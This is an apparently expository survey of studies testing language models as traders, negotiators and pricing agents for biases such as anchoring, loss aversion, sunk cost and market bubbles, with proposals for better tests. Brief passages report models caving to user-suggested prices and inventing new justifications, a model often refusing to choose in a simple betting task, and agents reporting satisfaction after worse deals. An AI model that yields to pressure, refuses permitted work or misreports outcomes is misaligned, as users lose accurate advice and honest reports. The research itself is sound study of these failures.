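Controlling for forecasts does not remove this problem, because the right decision can differ even when the forecast price change is the same. Suppose the price is 16 and an agent expects it to stay there for the next ten periods. A share earns 0.70 a period on average, while 16 in cash earns 0.80, and the share will eventually fetch only 14, so the agent should sell. If the price is 14 and the agent again expects no change, it has no reason to sell.

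Two situations would distinguish a disposition effect from good judgement. An agent that paid 18 for its shares and sees a price of 16 has a loss on an overpriced share, so it should sell, but a disposition effect would make it hold. An agent that paid 11 and sees 13 has a gain on an underpriced share, so it should hold, but a disposition effect would make it sell. Another way to test for the effect is to compare only agents in the same round of the same simulation, since they all face the same price but differ in what they paid. This comparison would still need to control for the agents' forecasts, because those that paid high prices were probably more optimistic.

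It is also unclear how well the agents knew their purchase prices. The prompt template lists cash, shares, the last three periods' prices and the agent's recent trades, but not the average purchase price, though agents could record that in their notes. Ouyang and Sui write that the bias persists across all their models, but their published estimates pool all fourteen models. In the market with only DeepSeek V3 agents, the price barely moved from 14, so there were almost no gains to realize. Their result is suggestive, and their existing data could support a much better test.

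### Loss aversion

A standard way to measure loss aversion is to offer a model a 50/50 bet to win X dollars or lose 100 dollars, and raise X until the model accepts. If it first accepts at 225 dollars, its loss-aversion coefficient, λ, is 2.25, the usual figure for people. Yee and Koh found 1.12 for GPT-4o mini, 1.18 for GPT-4o, 1.46 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 1.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, again with the prompt that asks for rational decisions.

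A model might also refuse such a bet because it dislikes risk in general. The tester can distinguish this from loss aversion by adding 100 dollars to every outcome, so that the choice is between a sure 100 and an even chance of nothing or 100 + X. A loss-averse model should be more willing to gamble in this version because it can't lose anything. A model that dislikes risk in general should behave much the same in both versions. Yee and Koh's published version of this check offers a sure 100 or a gamble for 150. At even odds that gamble is worth only 75 on average, so it isn't equivalent to the version with losses, and consistent answers across the two prove little.

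Bini and colleagues asked twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 sixteen questions, one of which tests loss aversion. Six questions concern preferences and ten concern beliefs. The table shows the share of human-like answers that the four largest models gave to the preference questions.

| Preference question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling over losses but not over gains | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
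| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Overweighting small probabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Judging each bet separately instead of together | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Avoiding bets with unknown odds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Being more impatient about today than about later dates | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

The same models did much better on the ten questions about beliefs, which cover errors such as ignoring sample size, anchoring and overconfidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five.

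Bini and colleagues then compared models within each family. Newer models were 41 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to answer a belief question rationally, but 23 points less likely to answer a preference question rationally. Compared with smaller models of the same generation, larger ones were 24 points more likely to be rational on belief questions and 33 points less likely on preference questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. They conjecture that larger models are better at finding statistical truths, and that training on human feedback gives them human-like preferences.

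The split between beliefs and preferences is plausible, but it rests on only six preference questions. Nearly every figure in the table is close to 0% or 100%, so a model asked the same question 100 times mostly gave the same answer. Repeating a question doesn't show how the model would answer a differently worded question about the same bias. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B showed no loss aversion, while Gemini 1.5 Pro showed it in 88% of its answers, so the large models differed widely on this bias.

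An investment task gave less clear support. Bini and colleagues showed six models price charts of 1,000 US stocks and asked how much of 1,000 units of money to put into each for a year, with the rest in a safe account. On average GPT-4 invested about half, Claude 3 Opus a third and Gemini 1.5 Pro two-thirds. People invest more in this task when the most eye-catching parts of the chart show good returns. Bini and colleagues report that larger models were closer to people in this respect, but of these three only Claude 3 Opus clearly showed the same pattern. The estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro are close to zero and slightly negative, and these models look more human only because their smaller versions responded in the opposite direction.

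### Reasoning models and risk

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models with 360 people and a rule that always picks the option with the highest expected payoff. They used three pairs of risky options and varied the order of the options, the wording (gains or losses), the explanation they asked for, and whether the prompt gave the odds or a list of past payoffs. They asked each model every question ten times and correlated its choices with those of the people and the rule.

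The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the expected-payoff rule. The conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations below 0.5. No leading model was close to people. The highest correlation with people was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. People's correlation with the rule was only 0.14, partly because Ge and colleagues chose bets on which people tend to depart from it.

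Training for mathematical reasoning seems to explain much of this gap. The version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, that was trained for mathematics followed the expected-payoff rule far more closely than the ordinary version did. The conversational models often changed their choice when the options swapped places or when the wording changed from gains to losses, but these changes had little effect on the reasoning models. People were less sensitive to the gain or loss wording than the conversational models were.

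Tests of trading ability should compare how models choose from stated odds and from past payoffs, because markets never state the odds. A 70% chance of 100 dollars, for example, can also be shown as a list of 20 past payoffs, 14 of them 100 dollars and the rest zero. With such lists, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 behaved almost the same as with stated odds, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved noticeably away from the expected-payoff rule, and the conversational models moved far from it. A test that uses only stated odds will therefore overrate many models as traders.

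Ge and colleagues also tried to estimate loss aversion (λ) by fitting a standard formula to the choices. For several reasoning models, λ hit their upper limit of 1,000 because the formula can't separate loss aversion from consistency when all the outcomes are losses. They then measured consistency separately for gains and losses. With stated odds, GPT-4.1 chose consistently among gains and almost randomly among losses. With lists of past payoffs, it did the reverse. Any single loss-aversion figure for such a model is therefore unreliable.

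These findings conflict with those of Bini and colleagues less than they seem to, because none of the twelve models in the earlier battery was a reasoning model and the two groups define rationality differently. Bini and colleagues define a rational chooser as risk-averse, while Ge and colleagues use a risk-neutral rule.

Models continued to move towards risk neutrality in 2026. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a study from Rethink Priorities, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The sure amount at which models switched was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount in a tie would refuse 9, accept 10 and score about 9.5.

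Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and its answers were less stable. Its switching point moved by up to 1.46 tokens depending on whether the prompt showed all eleven choices together or one at a time, a change that had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues also found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol gave surprisingly little weight to what was at stake, including legal constraints, and treated each choice as an arithmetic problem.

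An agent that is neutral about risk would pass many tests of rationality and still be a bad adviser. It would stake a retired client's 100,000 dollars on an even chance of 201,000 dollars or nothing, because the expected payoff is 500 dollars higher. A tester should therefore compare the agent's choices with the client's tolerance for risk as well as with the expected payoff. Mikaelson and colleagues used bets without losses, so their results do not show whether 2026 models are loss-averse.

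### Whether choices follow stated beliefs

If a model's trades follow its forecasts, a firm can improve the trades by correcting the forecasts. Ouyang and Sui found that when an agent's forecast return for the current period was ten percentage points higher, the agent was five to seven percentage points more likely to be a net buyer in the next period. The same difference in forecasts for ten periods ahead was associated with an increase of about two points. They contrast this with a survey-based study by Giglio and colleagues, in which real investors' portfolios responded only weakly to their stated expectations.

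The link between forecasts and trades may be tighter in models than in people, but one study measured whether an agent was a net buyer and the other measured how investors divided their wealth. The agents also had none of the costs and distractions of real investors. Ouyang and Sui add that a model writes its forecast into the same text from which it then produces its order. The order may follow the forecast partly because the model can read the forecast when it produces the order. A tester can check this by asking for the forecast and the order in separate prompts.

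Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, found that a model's choices can shift while its stated beliefs hardly change. He gave eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, repeated choices between a bond that always paid 3 dollars and a stock that paid either 10 or −10. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying 10, and a bad one had a 25% chance. The model was not told which kind it had, but it was shown the stock's payoff after every choice and could learn from it.

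The better choice depends on the probability p that the stock is good. The stock's expected payoff is 10p − 5, which is higher than the bond's 3 only when p is above 0.8. The odds that the stock is good start even, and each payoff of 10 triples them while each −10 divides them by three. After one good payoff p is 0.75, so the bond is still better on average. After two it is 0.9, and the stock is better. Since the model sees the stock's payoff whichever asset it picks, it doesn't need to buy the stock to learn about it.

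Before each choice, Zheng showed the models an unrelated image, such as a marriage proposal or a losing sports team, asked what it brought to mind, and told them it had nothing to do with the investment. The models chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive images than after negative ones. Their stated probabilities stayed close to the correct ones, and the models would have earned significantly more by acting on them. Neutral names for the two assets and an instruction to use the stated probabilities did not remove the images' effect.

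Zheng concludes that the models had correct beliefs but made the wrong choices, but the order of the questions may explain at least part of this gap. In the main experiment, the model described the image, chose an asset, saw the payoff, and then stated its probability. When Zheng moved the probability question to directly after the image, the images shifted the stated probabilities as well as the choices. An image may therefore affect whichever answer comes next.

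The effect was smaller in the GPT-5 models, and larger when a model reported low confidence. It is still a risk for agents that read a client's messages before trading, since those messages may contain good or bad news unrelated to the investment. Training on emotional text had a similar effect. Zheng fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o mini on invented financial news, and the copy trained on good news chose the stock 59% of the time, against 34% for the copy trained on bad news. With invented restaurant reviews, the figures were 51% for the copy trained on favourable reviews and 42% for the one trained on complaints.

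## Testing a model that negotiates or sets prices

Unlike a model that forecasts returns, a model that negotiates often has no series of past values to extrapolate, only the other side's offer and its own limit. Its likelier fault is then anchoring, or being pulled toward an irrelevant number, which could be the opening offer or the latest one.

An opening offer is usually somewhat relevant, though. A seller who asks $550 for a camera may well have higher costs than one who asks $520, so a buyer who knows nothing else should expect to pay a little more. A tester can remove this reason to pay more by telling the model the seller's cost or that the opening price was chosen at random.

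### High openings, low openings and the order of offers

The basic test runs the same negotiation with a high and a low opening offer and compares the agreed prices:

$$A = \frac{P_{\text{high}} - P_{\text{low}}}{O_{\text{high}} - O_{\text{low}}}$$

Here O is the opening offer, P is the average price agreed after it, and A is the change in P divided by the change in O. A is 0 if the opening has no effect and 1 if the agreed price moves as far as the opening did. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), models bargained over a camera that the seller offered at $550 in some runs and $520 in others. Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $444.60 on average after the higher opening and $432.10 after the lower one, so A is 12.5/30, or 0.42. A was 0.49 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 0.18 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. These are old models, and the averages are reported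 without margins of error.

A positive A doesn't show whether the opening changed the buyer's behaviour, the seller's or both. The seller was a model too, and its own opening offer may have made it hold out for more. To test the buyer alone, the tester should replace the seller with a script that makes the same second, third and fourth offers and accepts at the same price, whatever the opening was.

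Telling the pull of the first offer from the pull of the latest is harder, because the order of one seller's offers carries information: a falling price is a concession. Quotes from separate suppliers avoid this. The tester gives the model three quotes for the same goods, $80, $100 and $120, and asks what to offer a fourth supplier. The answer shouldn't depend on the order, so the tester runs all six orders many times and fits

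$$P = c + w_{\text{first}}\,q_{\text{first}} + w_{\text{last}}\,q_{\text{last}} + \text{noise}$$

where q is a quote. Both weights should be zero. If w_first is 0.2, the model offers $8 more when the $120 quote comes first than when the $80 quote does. Running only the rising and falling orders would miss a model that favours both ends equally, because the two pulls would cancel. Dates on the quotes help to separate the latest quote from the last one printed, just as period labels do for number series.

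Correlations between opening and final terms are a poor substitute for these tests. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models over the quantity and payment in a supply contract. When the buyer opened, the opening and final quantities had a correlation of 0.91, mostly because buyers who privately knew that demand was likely to be high both opened and ended with large orders. Among buyers with the same demand, the correlation fell to between 0.31 and 0.35. The correlation for payments stayed between 0.63 and 0.69 among these buyers, but those figures pool nine models, and a model that habitually opens and ends high would raise the correlation without any anchoring.

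The outcome also depends heavily on the other side's model. As a buyer, GPT-5.2 took 38% of the joint profit against a copy of itself, 43% against Gemini 3 Pro and 66% against Qwen3-Max, so a tester should run the anchoring test with several opposing models.

### Sellers that open high

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, simulated haggling over 161 items from a dataset of Craigslist bargaining. Each side had a target price, and in the main experiment the same model played buyer and seller. In the baseline, neither side got advice on tactics. In a second condition, they prompted the seller to open above its target price, without saying by how much. In a third, they also revealed this tactic to the buyer in its prompt.

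Takenami and colleagues scored each agreed price with a utility formula that is hard to read, so the table converts their average scores into a position between the buyer's target price (0%) and the seller's (100%).

| Model | Baseline | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 85% | 71% |
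| Qwen2.5 32B | 69% | 97% | 83% |

The seller's high opening offer raised the price a lot for every model, and GPT-4o buyers paid almost exactly the seller's target price. Warning the buyer reversed part of the increase, from a sixth for GPT-4o to half for Qwen2.5.

I would not put all of this down to anchoring, is what a sceptical reader might say, and the objection is fair.

A seller that opens at its target has to go below the target to make any concession, while one that opens higher can concede and still get its target. If the two parties split the difference between their openings, a higher opening from the seller raises the final price without any error of judgement. In one pair of negotiations over an apartment, raising the opening by $200 raised the final price by $300, a ratio (A) of 1.5, which is more than a pull towards the opening could produce by itself. The study had no condition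 with a low opening.

After each deal, both models filled in a 16-question satisfaction survey designed for people. GPT-4o buyers gave slightly higher ratings after the high opening, even though they had paid more. Takenami and colleagues suggest that a buyer counts the seller's concession as a success. So an agent's report that a negotiation went well is not evidence that it got a good price.

They then replaced the buyer with a reasoning model and kept the seller the same. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost less to the high opening than Qwen2.5 (0.26 against 0.41 on the utility scale), and nothing when warned. OpenAI's o1 lost as much as GPT-4o without a warning (0.40 against 0.38) and less with one (0.20 against 0.32). When the warned buyers faced the same opening, o1 got a lower price than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 negotiations. But o1 also got better prices in the baseline, so most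 of this advantage came from general bargaining skill, not resistance to the anchor.

### The first offer to arrive

Purchasing agents show a much stronger preference for early offers. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents searched for a restaurant or contractor, messaged several, and paid for one of the proposals they received. Every model favoured the first proposal to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and almost none chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions.

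Paying for the first acceptable proposal looks more like stopping early than like anchoring, because the agent never compares that proposal with the others. This costs the customer nothing if the proposals are equally good, so a tester should make the last one the cheapest. The tester should also send the three proposals one at a time in some runs and in a single message in others. An agent that picks the cheapest from the single message but the first from the sequence can compare offers but doesn't wait for them.

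List order had less effect. When the search returned three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, but the small model Qwen3-4B chose the last one 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. However, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position significantly changed what shopping agents bought, other things being equal, so a tester shouldn't assume that a large model is unaffected by order.

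A seller can make a similar mistake. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller agent facing three buyers who all opened between $9.00 and $10.50. The agent pursued Buyer 1, who had made the highest bid of $10.50, and never tested Buyer 3, whose budget was $40.11 against Buyer 1's $25.40. The agent may have favoured Buyer 1 because of the higher bid, because that buyer was numbered first, or both, and one transcript is not enough to tell which.

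### Search results and abandoned work

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten recent models that search for information before they answer. They used a document as the anchor rather than a number. Each agent had to answer a question about invented people and events, such as who directed a fictional symposium, and could take three actions, each time either searching or opening a document. The first results page always held one document naming the right person, one naming a wrong person and one irrelevant document. Xiao and Yu swapped the order of the right and wrong documents and measured how much more often the agent gave the wrong name when the wrong document came first. In the passive version, the agent could not search, and the prompt contained all five relevant documents in full.

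They also tested for a sunk-cost effect, the tendency to stick with a course of action because of what one has already spent on it. They filled the agent's history with either ten searches along a dead end or ten equally long neutral searches, then let it continue for up to 12 actions. They measured how much less often the agent switched to a productive line of search after the dead end than after the neutral searches. All effects in the table are in percentage points.

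| Model | Order effect, searching | Order effect, passive | Searches ending without a definite answer | Sunk-cost effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% | 15.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 (unreliable) | 0.0 | 27% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% | 3.6 |
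| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% | 17.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% | 0.0 |

The order effect nearly vanished when the models received all the documents at once, but that task was also easier, because three of the five documents named the right person and a model could find the answer by counting. When the models had to search, the first results page had one document naming the right person and one naming the wrong person, and three actions were just enough to search once and open both. An agent that has seen only those two documents should report that they conflict. GLM-5 usually did, which is why its order effect is so small. In the few trials where the wrong document came first and GLM-5 still gave a definite answer, it nearly always gave the wrong name.

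The models also went wrong at different points. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 trials, and it never gave the wrong name after doing so. It erred by answering before it had opened the right document, much as the purchasing agents chose too soon. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 trials but still gave the wrong name in 69% of them.

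Qwen3-Next accounts for most of the spread in the sunk-cost results. It switched in every trial without a history, in 87% after neutral searches, and in 23.5% after the dead end. Xiao and Yu found that describing the earlier work as the agent's own rather than someone else's made no reliable difference. In people, sunk-cost effects depend partly on personal responsibility for a losing choice, so the models may simply tend to continue whatever pattern the prompt contains. These results are weak evidence about how an agent would treat a losing investment, which the disposition-effect tests measure more directly.

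### Prices that the user suggests

In Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, the

 model acts as a pricing strategist and recommends a launch price for a premium T-shirt. The prompt gives the unit cost ($12), the target margin and competitors' prices. Across 350,000 recommendations, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a median of $65 without any suggestion, and GPT-5.4 Mini $58. The experimenters then added one sentence such as "My direct manager suggested $X to be the right price", and varied both the price and its source. Their results for high and low suggestions, averaged over seven sources, give these values of A:

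| Suggested prices | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% below and above the model's own median | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| About 55% below and above | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| $10 and $160 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Both models gave less weight to suggestions that made less economic sense, as a competent adviser would. It is also reasonable to give a plausible suggestion some weight, since a manager may know something the brief leaves out. Claude's A for the nearest pair was 0.30 when the source was an intern and 0.63 when it was the consulting firm McKinsey.

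The experiment also shows why a tester needs both a high and a low suggestion. When an intern suggested $58, GPT-5.4 Mini's own median, the model's average recommendation rose by about $6, to $63. A pull towards $58 can't explain a rise past $58. Comparing the results of a high and a low suggestion cancels out any shift common to both.

The timing of the suggested price had the largest effect. When the experimenters let the model answer first, then asked whether it was sure and suggested a price, Claude switched to exactly that price at least 97% of the time if it was within 20% of Claude's median. It switched to $160, far above prices in the product's category, 13% of the time after one challenge and 83% after up to five. In one case it went from $48 to $160 and wrote a new justification for it. GPT-5.4 Mini switched to the nearer prices in 26% to 66% of cases after one challenge, and never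 switched to $160. Neither model accepted $1,000.

Every challenge included both a question and a price, so the experiment cannot show whether the model was giving way to doubt or following the latest number. A tester should add a challenge with no price. To separate the effects of the first and latest numbers, the tester can also suggest $52 before the model answers and $78 afterwards, then repeat the test with the prices swapped.

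These suggestions came from third parties, whereas Xiao and Yu tested the user's own view. They added a line to some questions, in which the user named the wrong person, expressed some doubt and asked the agent to check. Accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. Luna included the suggested name in 79% of its searches, compared with 14% without the suggestion, and so found much less evidence against it. Firms can't assume that one developer's models are more independent than another's, since Claude Haiku yielded to suggestions about prices more than GPT-5.4 Mini did.

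### Trends in offers

These experiments concern opening prices, early proposals, the order of documents and suggestions from users. None tests whether a negotiating model follows trends, and a model could fail all of them without projecting a trend. Evidence that a model anchors on a number, even the latest one, is therefore not evidence that it extrapolates.

One direct test uses a scripted supplier that offers $100, then $96, then $92. The prompt states that the supplier cannot go below $91, and the tester asks the model to forecast the next offer. A model that answers $88 has projected the trend past the stated limit. For an agent that sets prices from competitors' past prices, the tester can use the simulated-series test with the series labelled as prices.

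## Testing many model traders in one market

In the tests described so far, a model's forecast had no effect on the numbers it was forecasting. In a market, traders act on their forecasts and their orders move the price, so a small error that many agents share can grow into a bubble. Errors can also vanish if agents err in opposite directions or if their trading soon proves them wrong.

### When a forecast moves the price

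A market that del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) used in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* is simple enough to work through by hand. Six agents forecast the next price for 50 periods, and a formula turns their average forecast, F, into the price. There are two versions:

$$p = \tfrac{20}{21}(F + 3) + \text{noise} \qquad\qquad p = \tfrac{20}{21}(123 - F) + \text{noise}$$

In the left-hand formula, higher forecasts raise the price, as in a stock market where people buy what they expect to rise. In the right-hand formula, higher forecasts lower the price, as in a crop market where farmers who expect a high price plant more. In both markets, the price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60.

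If all six agents forecast 70, the price in the stock market is 69.5, so they are almost right and have little reason to change their forecasts. In the crop market the price is 50.5, so they are wrong by almost 20. If three agents forecast 70 and three forecast 50, their errors cancel and the price is 60 in both markets.

The stock market also penalises an agent that forecasts the right value when the others do not. Each agent earns up to 1,300 points a period, falling to zero once its forecast misses the price by 7. If five agents forecast 70 and one forecasts the right value of 60, the price is 67.9, so the five earn about 1,190 points each and the sixth earns nothing.

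In an earlier experiment with these formulas, people followed trends in the stock market but not in the crop market. For each unit the price had just risen, they raised their forecast by an average of 0.67 units in the stock market and about zero in the crop market. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found the same difference between markets in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the stock market, GPT-4 followed trends about as strongly as people did, and GPT-3.5 followed them more strongly.

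The agents also followed trends under the same conditions as people, which is fairly strong evidence of a shared pattern. But the prompt described the kind of market to the agents, and following a trend is profitable in a market where others do so. The agents also differed from each other less than people do. The implementation mattered too, since GPT-4 agents that could see only their latest previous reply failed to settle near 60 in either market, although every prompt contained the full price history.

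One GPT-3.5 bubble ended more or less by accident. After a long rise, one agent wrote that the price would keep rising but lowered its forecast by 2.5. The price stopped rising, and within a few periods all the agents were forecasting a fall. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the odd forecast to randomness in the model's output.

### Biased agents without bubbles, and bubbles without biased agents

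Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, ran a similar stock market with 15 models. Their agents forecast prices two periods ahead, up to a limit of 1,000. The agents knew the dividend (3 a period) and the interest rate (5%), which together imply a value of 60. The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. They also tested whether each agent's forecasts were biased, meaning wrong in a consistent direction compared with the prices that followed. The average prices below are calculated from their measure of overpricing.

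| Six identical agents | Markets with a bubble | Average price | Agents with biased forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 430 | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 255 | 75% |
| o3 | 100% | 145 | 22% |
| People | 83% | 204 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 187 | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 76 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 60 | 81% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 60 | 0% |

Every GPT-4o mini agent was biased but none of the model's markets had a bubble, whereas most o3 agents were unbiased and all of the o3 markets had one. This is partly because a price rise that every agent forecasts largely happens, so the forecasts look accurate while the rise lasts. The bias test also detects small errors more easily when the price hardly moves. A tester therefore cannot infer how a market will behave from its agents' individual scores.

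Qwen3-32B, the model that overreacted at every level of persistence in the tests on simulated series, produced a bubble in 6 of 15 identical markets, so one or two runs could easily have misled a tester. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles with its written reasoning switched on but none with it switched off. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles need a model that can project an accelerating trend but can't work out that the asset is worth 60.

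### The laboratory auction

Agents in the forecasting markets never trade, but they do in Ouyang and Sui's test for a disposition effect. In that market, cash earns 5% interest and a share pays an average dividend of 0.7, so a share is worth 0.7/0.05 = 14. The buyback at 14 after the last period keeps the value constant, since a share with one period left is worth (14 + 0.7)/1.05 = 14.

In each period, every agent submits orders to buy at or below a stated price or to sell at or above one. The software then tries each price that appears in an order and picks the one at which the most shares change hands. Suppose the orders are these:

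| Price | Shares wanted at this price | Shares offered at this price | Buyers at this price or higher | Sellers at this price or lower | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 16 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 17 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Five shares trade at a price of 15. If no buy order meets a sell order, the software reports the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer. Agents cannot borrow or sell shares they do not own.

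These rules allow a large bubble. An agent that never trades has its cash grow from 100 to about 358 over the 20 periods, while the number of shares stays fixed. Agents therefore have far more money to bid up the price at the end than at the start.

### Do the traders extrapolate?

Ouyang and Sui asked the agents in each period to forecast the price for that period and for two, five and ten periods later, and regressed the implied returns on the four latest past returns. These are the weights with full statistical controls:

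| Past return | Forecast for this period | 2 periods ahead | 5 periods ahead | 10 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0.121 | 0.347 | 0.468 | 0.438 |
| 1 period earlier | 0.212 | 0.413 | 0.488 | 0.380 |
| 2 periods earlier | 0.182 | 0.297 | 0.313 | 0.120 |
| 3 periods earlier | 0.103 | 0.159 | 0.128 | −0.081 |

In forecasts for the current period, the weights fall from 0.212 to 0.103 as the returns get older, which Ouyang and Sui describe as a recency bias. But the latest return gets a weight of only 0.121. The models clearly favor the latest return only in the ten-period forecasts.

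The paper also emphasizes that the weight on the latest return rises with the horizon, from 0.121 for the current period to 0.608 for ten periods ahead. The 0.608 comes from a regression with fewer controls, and the full set reduces it to 0.438. Some increase is expected, since a ten-period return adds up ten periods of price changes. If the agents had expected the latest return to have the same effect in every period, the weight would have exceeded 1. Instead, they projected a rise that continued for a few periods and then flattened.

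It is less clear that the agents were wrong. Ouyang and Sui treat the positive weights as an error because the fundamental value never changes. But the agents earned a bonus for forecasting the market price, which tended to climb for a while before it fell back. When buy orders exceeded sell orders in one period, the price usually rose in the next. The paper lacks the benchmark used for real stocks, a regression of later returns on the same past returns, though the existing data would support it.

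### Two versions of nearly the same experiment

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had already run this market with other models in *LLM Trading*, over 30 periods instead of 20. They also ran it with people, in 19 markets of about 18 participants each. Both research teams put 20 copies of one model in a market and measured mispricing as the average squared distance between the price and 14.

| Traders | Ouyang and Sui | Henning and colleagues |
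|---|---|---|
| People | – | 429.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.8 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 106.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.7 | – |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 0.79 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 26.4 |
| Grok-2 | – | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.001 | – |

The square root gives the typical distance in units of price. It is about 10.7 for Llama 3.1, the largest of any model, and 20.7 for people, whose prices averaged 31 and reached 102. Henning and colleagues conclude that models trade much more rationally than people and should not stand in for them in experiments.

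Ouyang and Sui conclude that model traders reproduce well-known human patterns. They checked whether the relationships between forecasts, orders and prices had the same sign as in people, but they had no human markets of their own. Model traders can err in the same direction as people but by much less, so this part of the disagreement is mostly about what counts as a resemblance.

In the DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 markets, all the agents had portfolios of equal value, to within rounding. They must have hardly traded, because otherwise the random dividends would have made some richer than others. A price that stays at 14 because nobody wants to trade is weaker evidence of good judgement than one that traders push back to 14.

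GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are the real conflict, since each priced the share almost correctly in one laboratory and overpriced it in the other. The way of averaging does not explain it. Henning and colleagues seem to have measured the error of the average price path, which hides errors in opposite directions. Their summary of individual prices implies mispricing of about 1.6 for GPT-4o and 1.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still far below 27.6 and 18.5. (The same summary implies about 7 for GPT-3.5 and not 26.4, so not all of their figures fit together.)

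Ouyang and Sui's prompt states that a share's value is exactly 14 at all times, which one would expect to help agents more than leaving them to work this out, as Henning and colleagues did. But Henning and colleagues repeatedly warned their agents that a share bought for more than 14 near the end might fetch only 14, and gave an example in which three shares priced at 20 pay out 42 instead of 60. Perhaps a concrete warning about losing money works better than a valuation formula.

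Other differences could have made bubbles more likely in Ouyang and Sui's version. Their template showed only the last three periods of prices, enough to see a trend but not where it began. They also instructed the agents to analyse recent price trends before forecasting or trading. Henning and colleagues restricted orders to a band around the latest price, which slows any rise, while Ouyang and Sui required only that the price be positive. The two experiments may also have used different releases of GPT-4o, and Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model.

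Neither group varied these features one at a time. A simple way to do so is to start from one prompt and replace a single feature per run, keeping the model version fixed. A tester could also simplify the model's task, as in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, where Llama 3.1 8B chose only whether to buy or sell and fixed rules set the price and size of each order. The simulated market still reproduced a pattern from real markets, where returns are lower after a price has come close to its all-time high. If a bubble still forms when the model chooses only whether to buy or sell, that choice is enough to cause it.

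### Prompts that enlarge or shrink a bubble

Ouyang and Sui next gave every agent in a market an extra instruction that either encouraged or discouraged one habit of thought. They tested twenty habits, including chasing momentum, following the crowd and believing that this time is different. With no extra instruction the result was 16.96, which appears to be an average price, though they do not state the units.

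| Habit | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that this time is different | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Chasing momentum | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying in order to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
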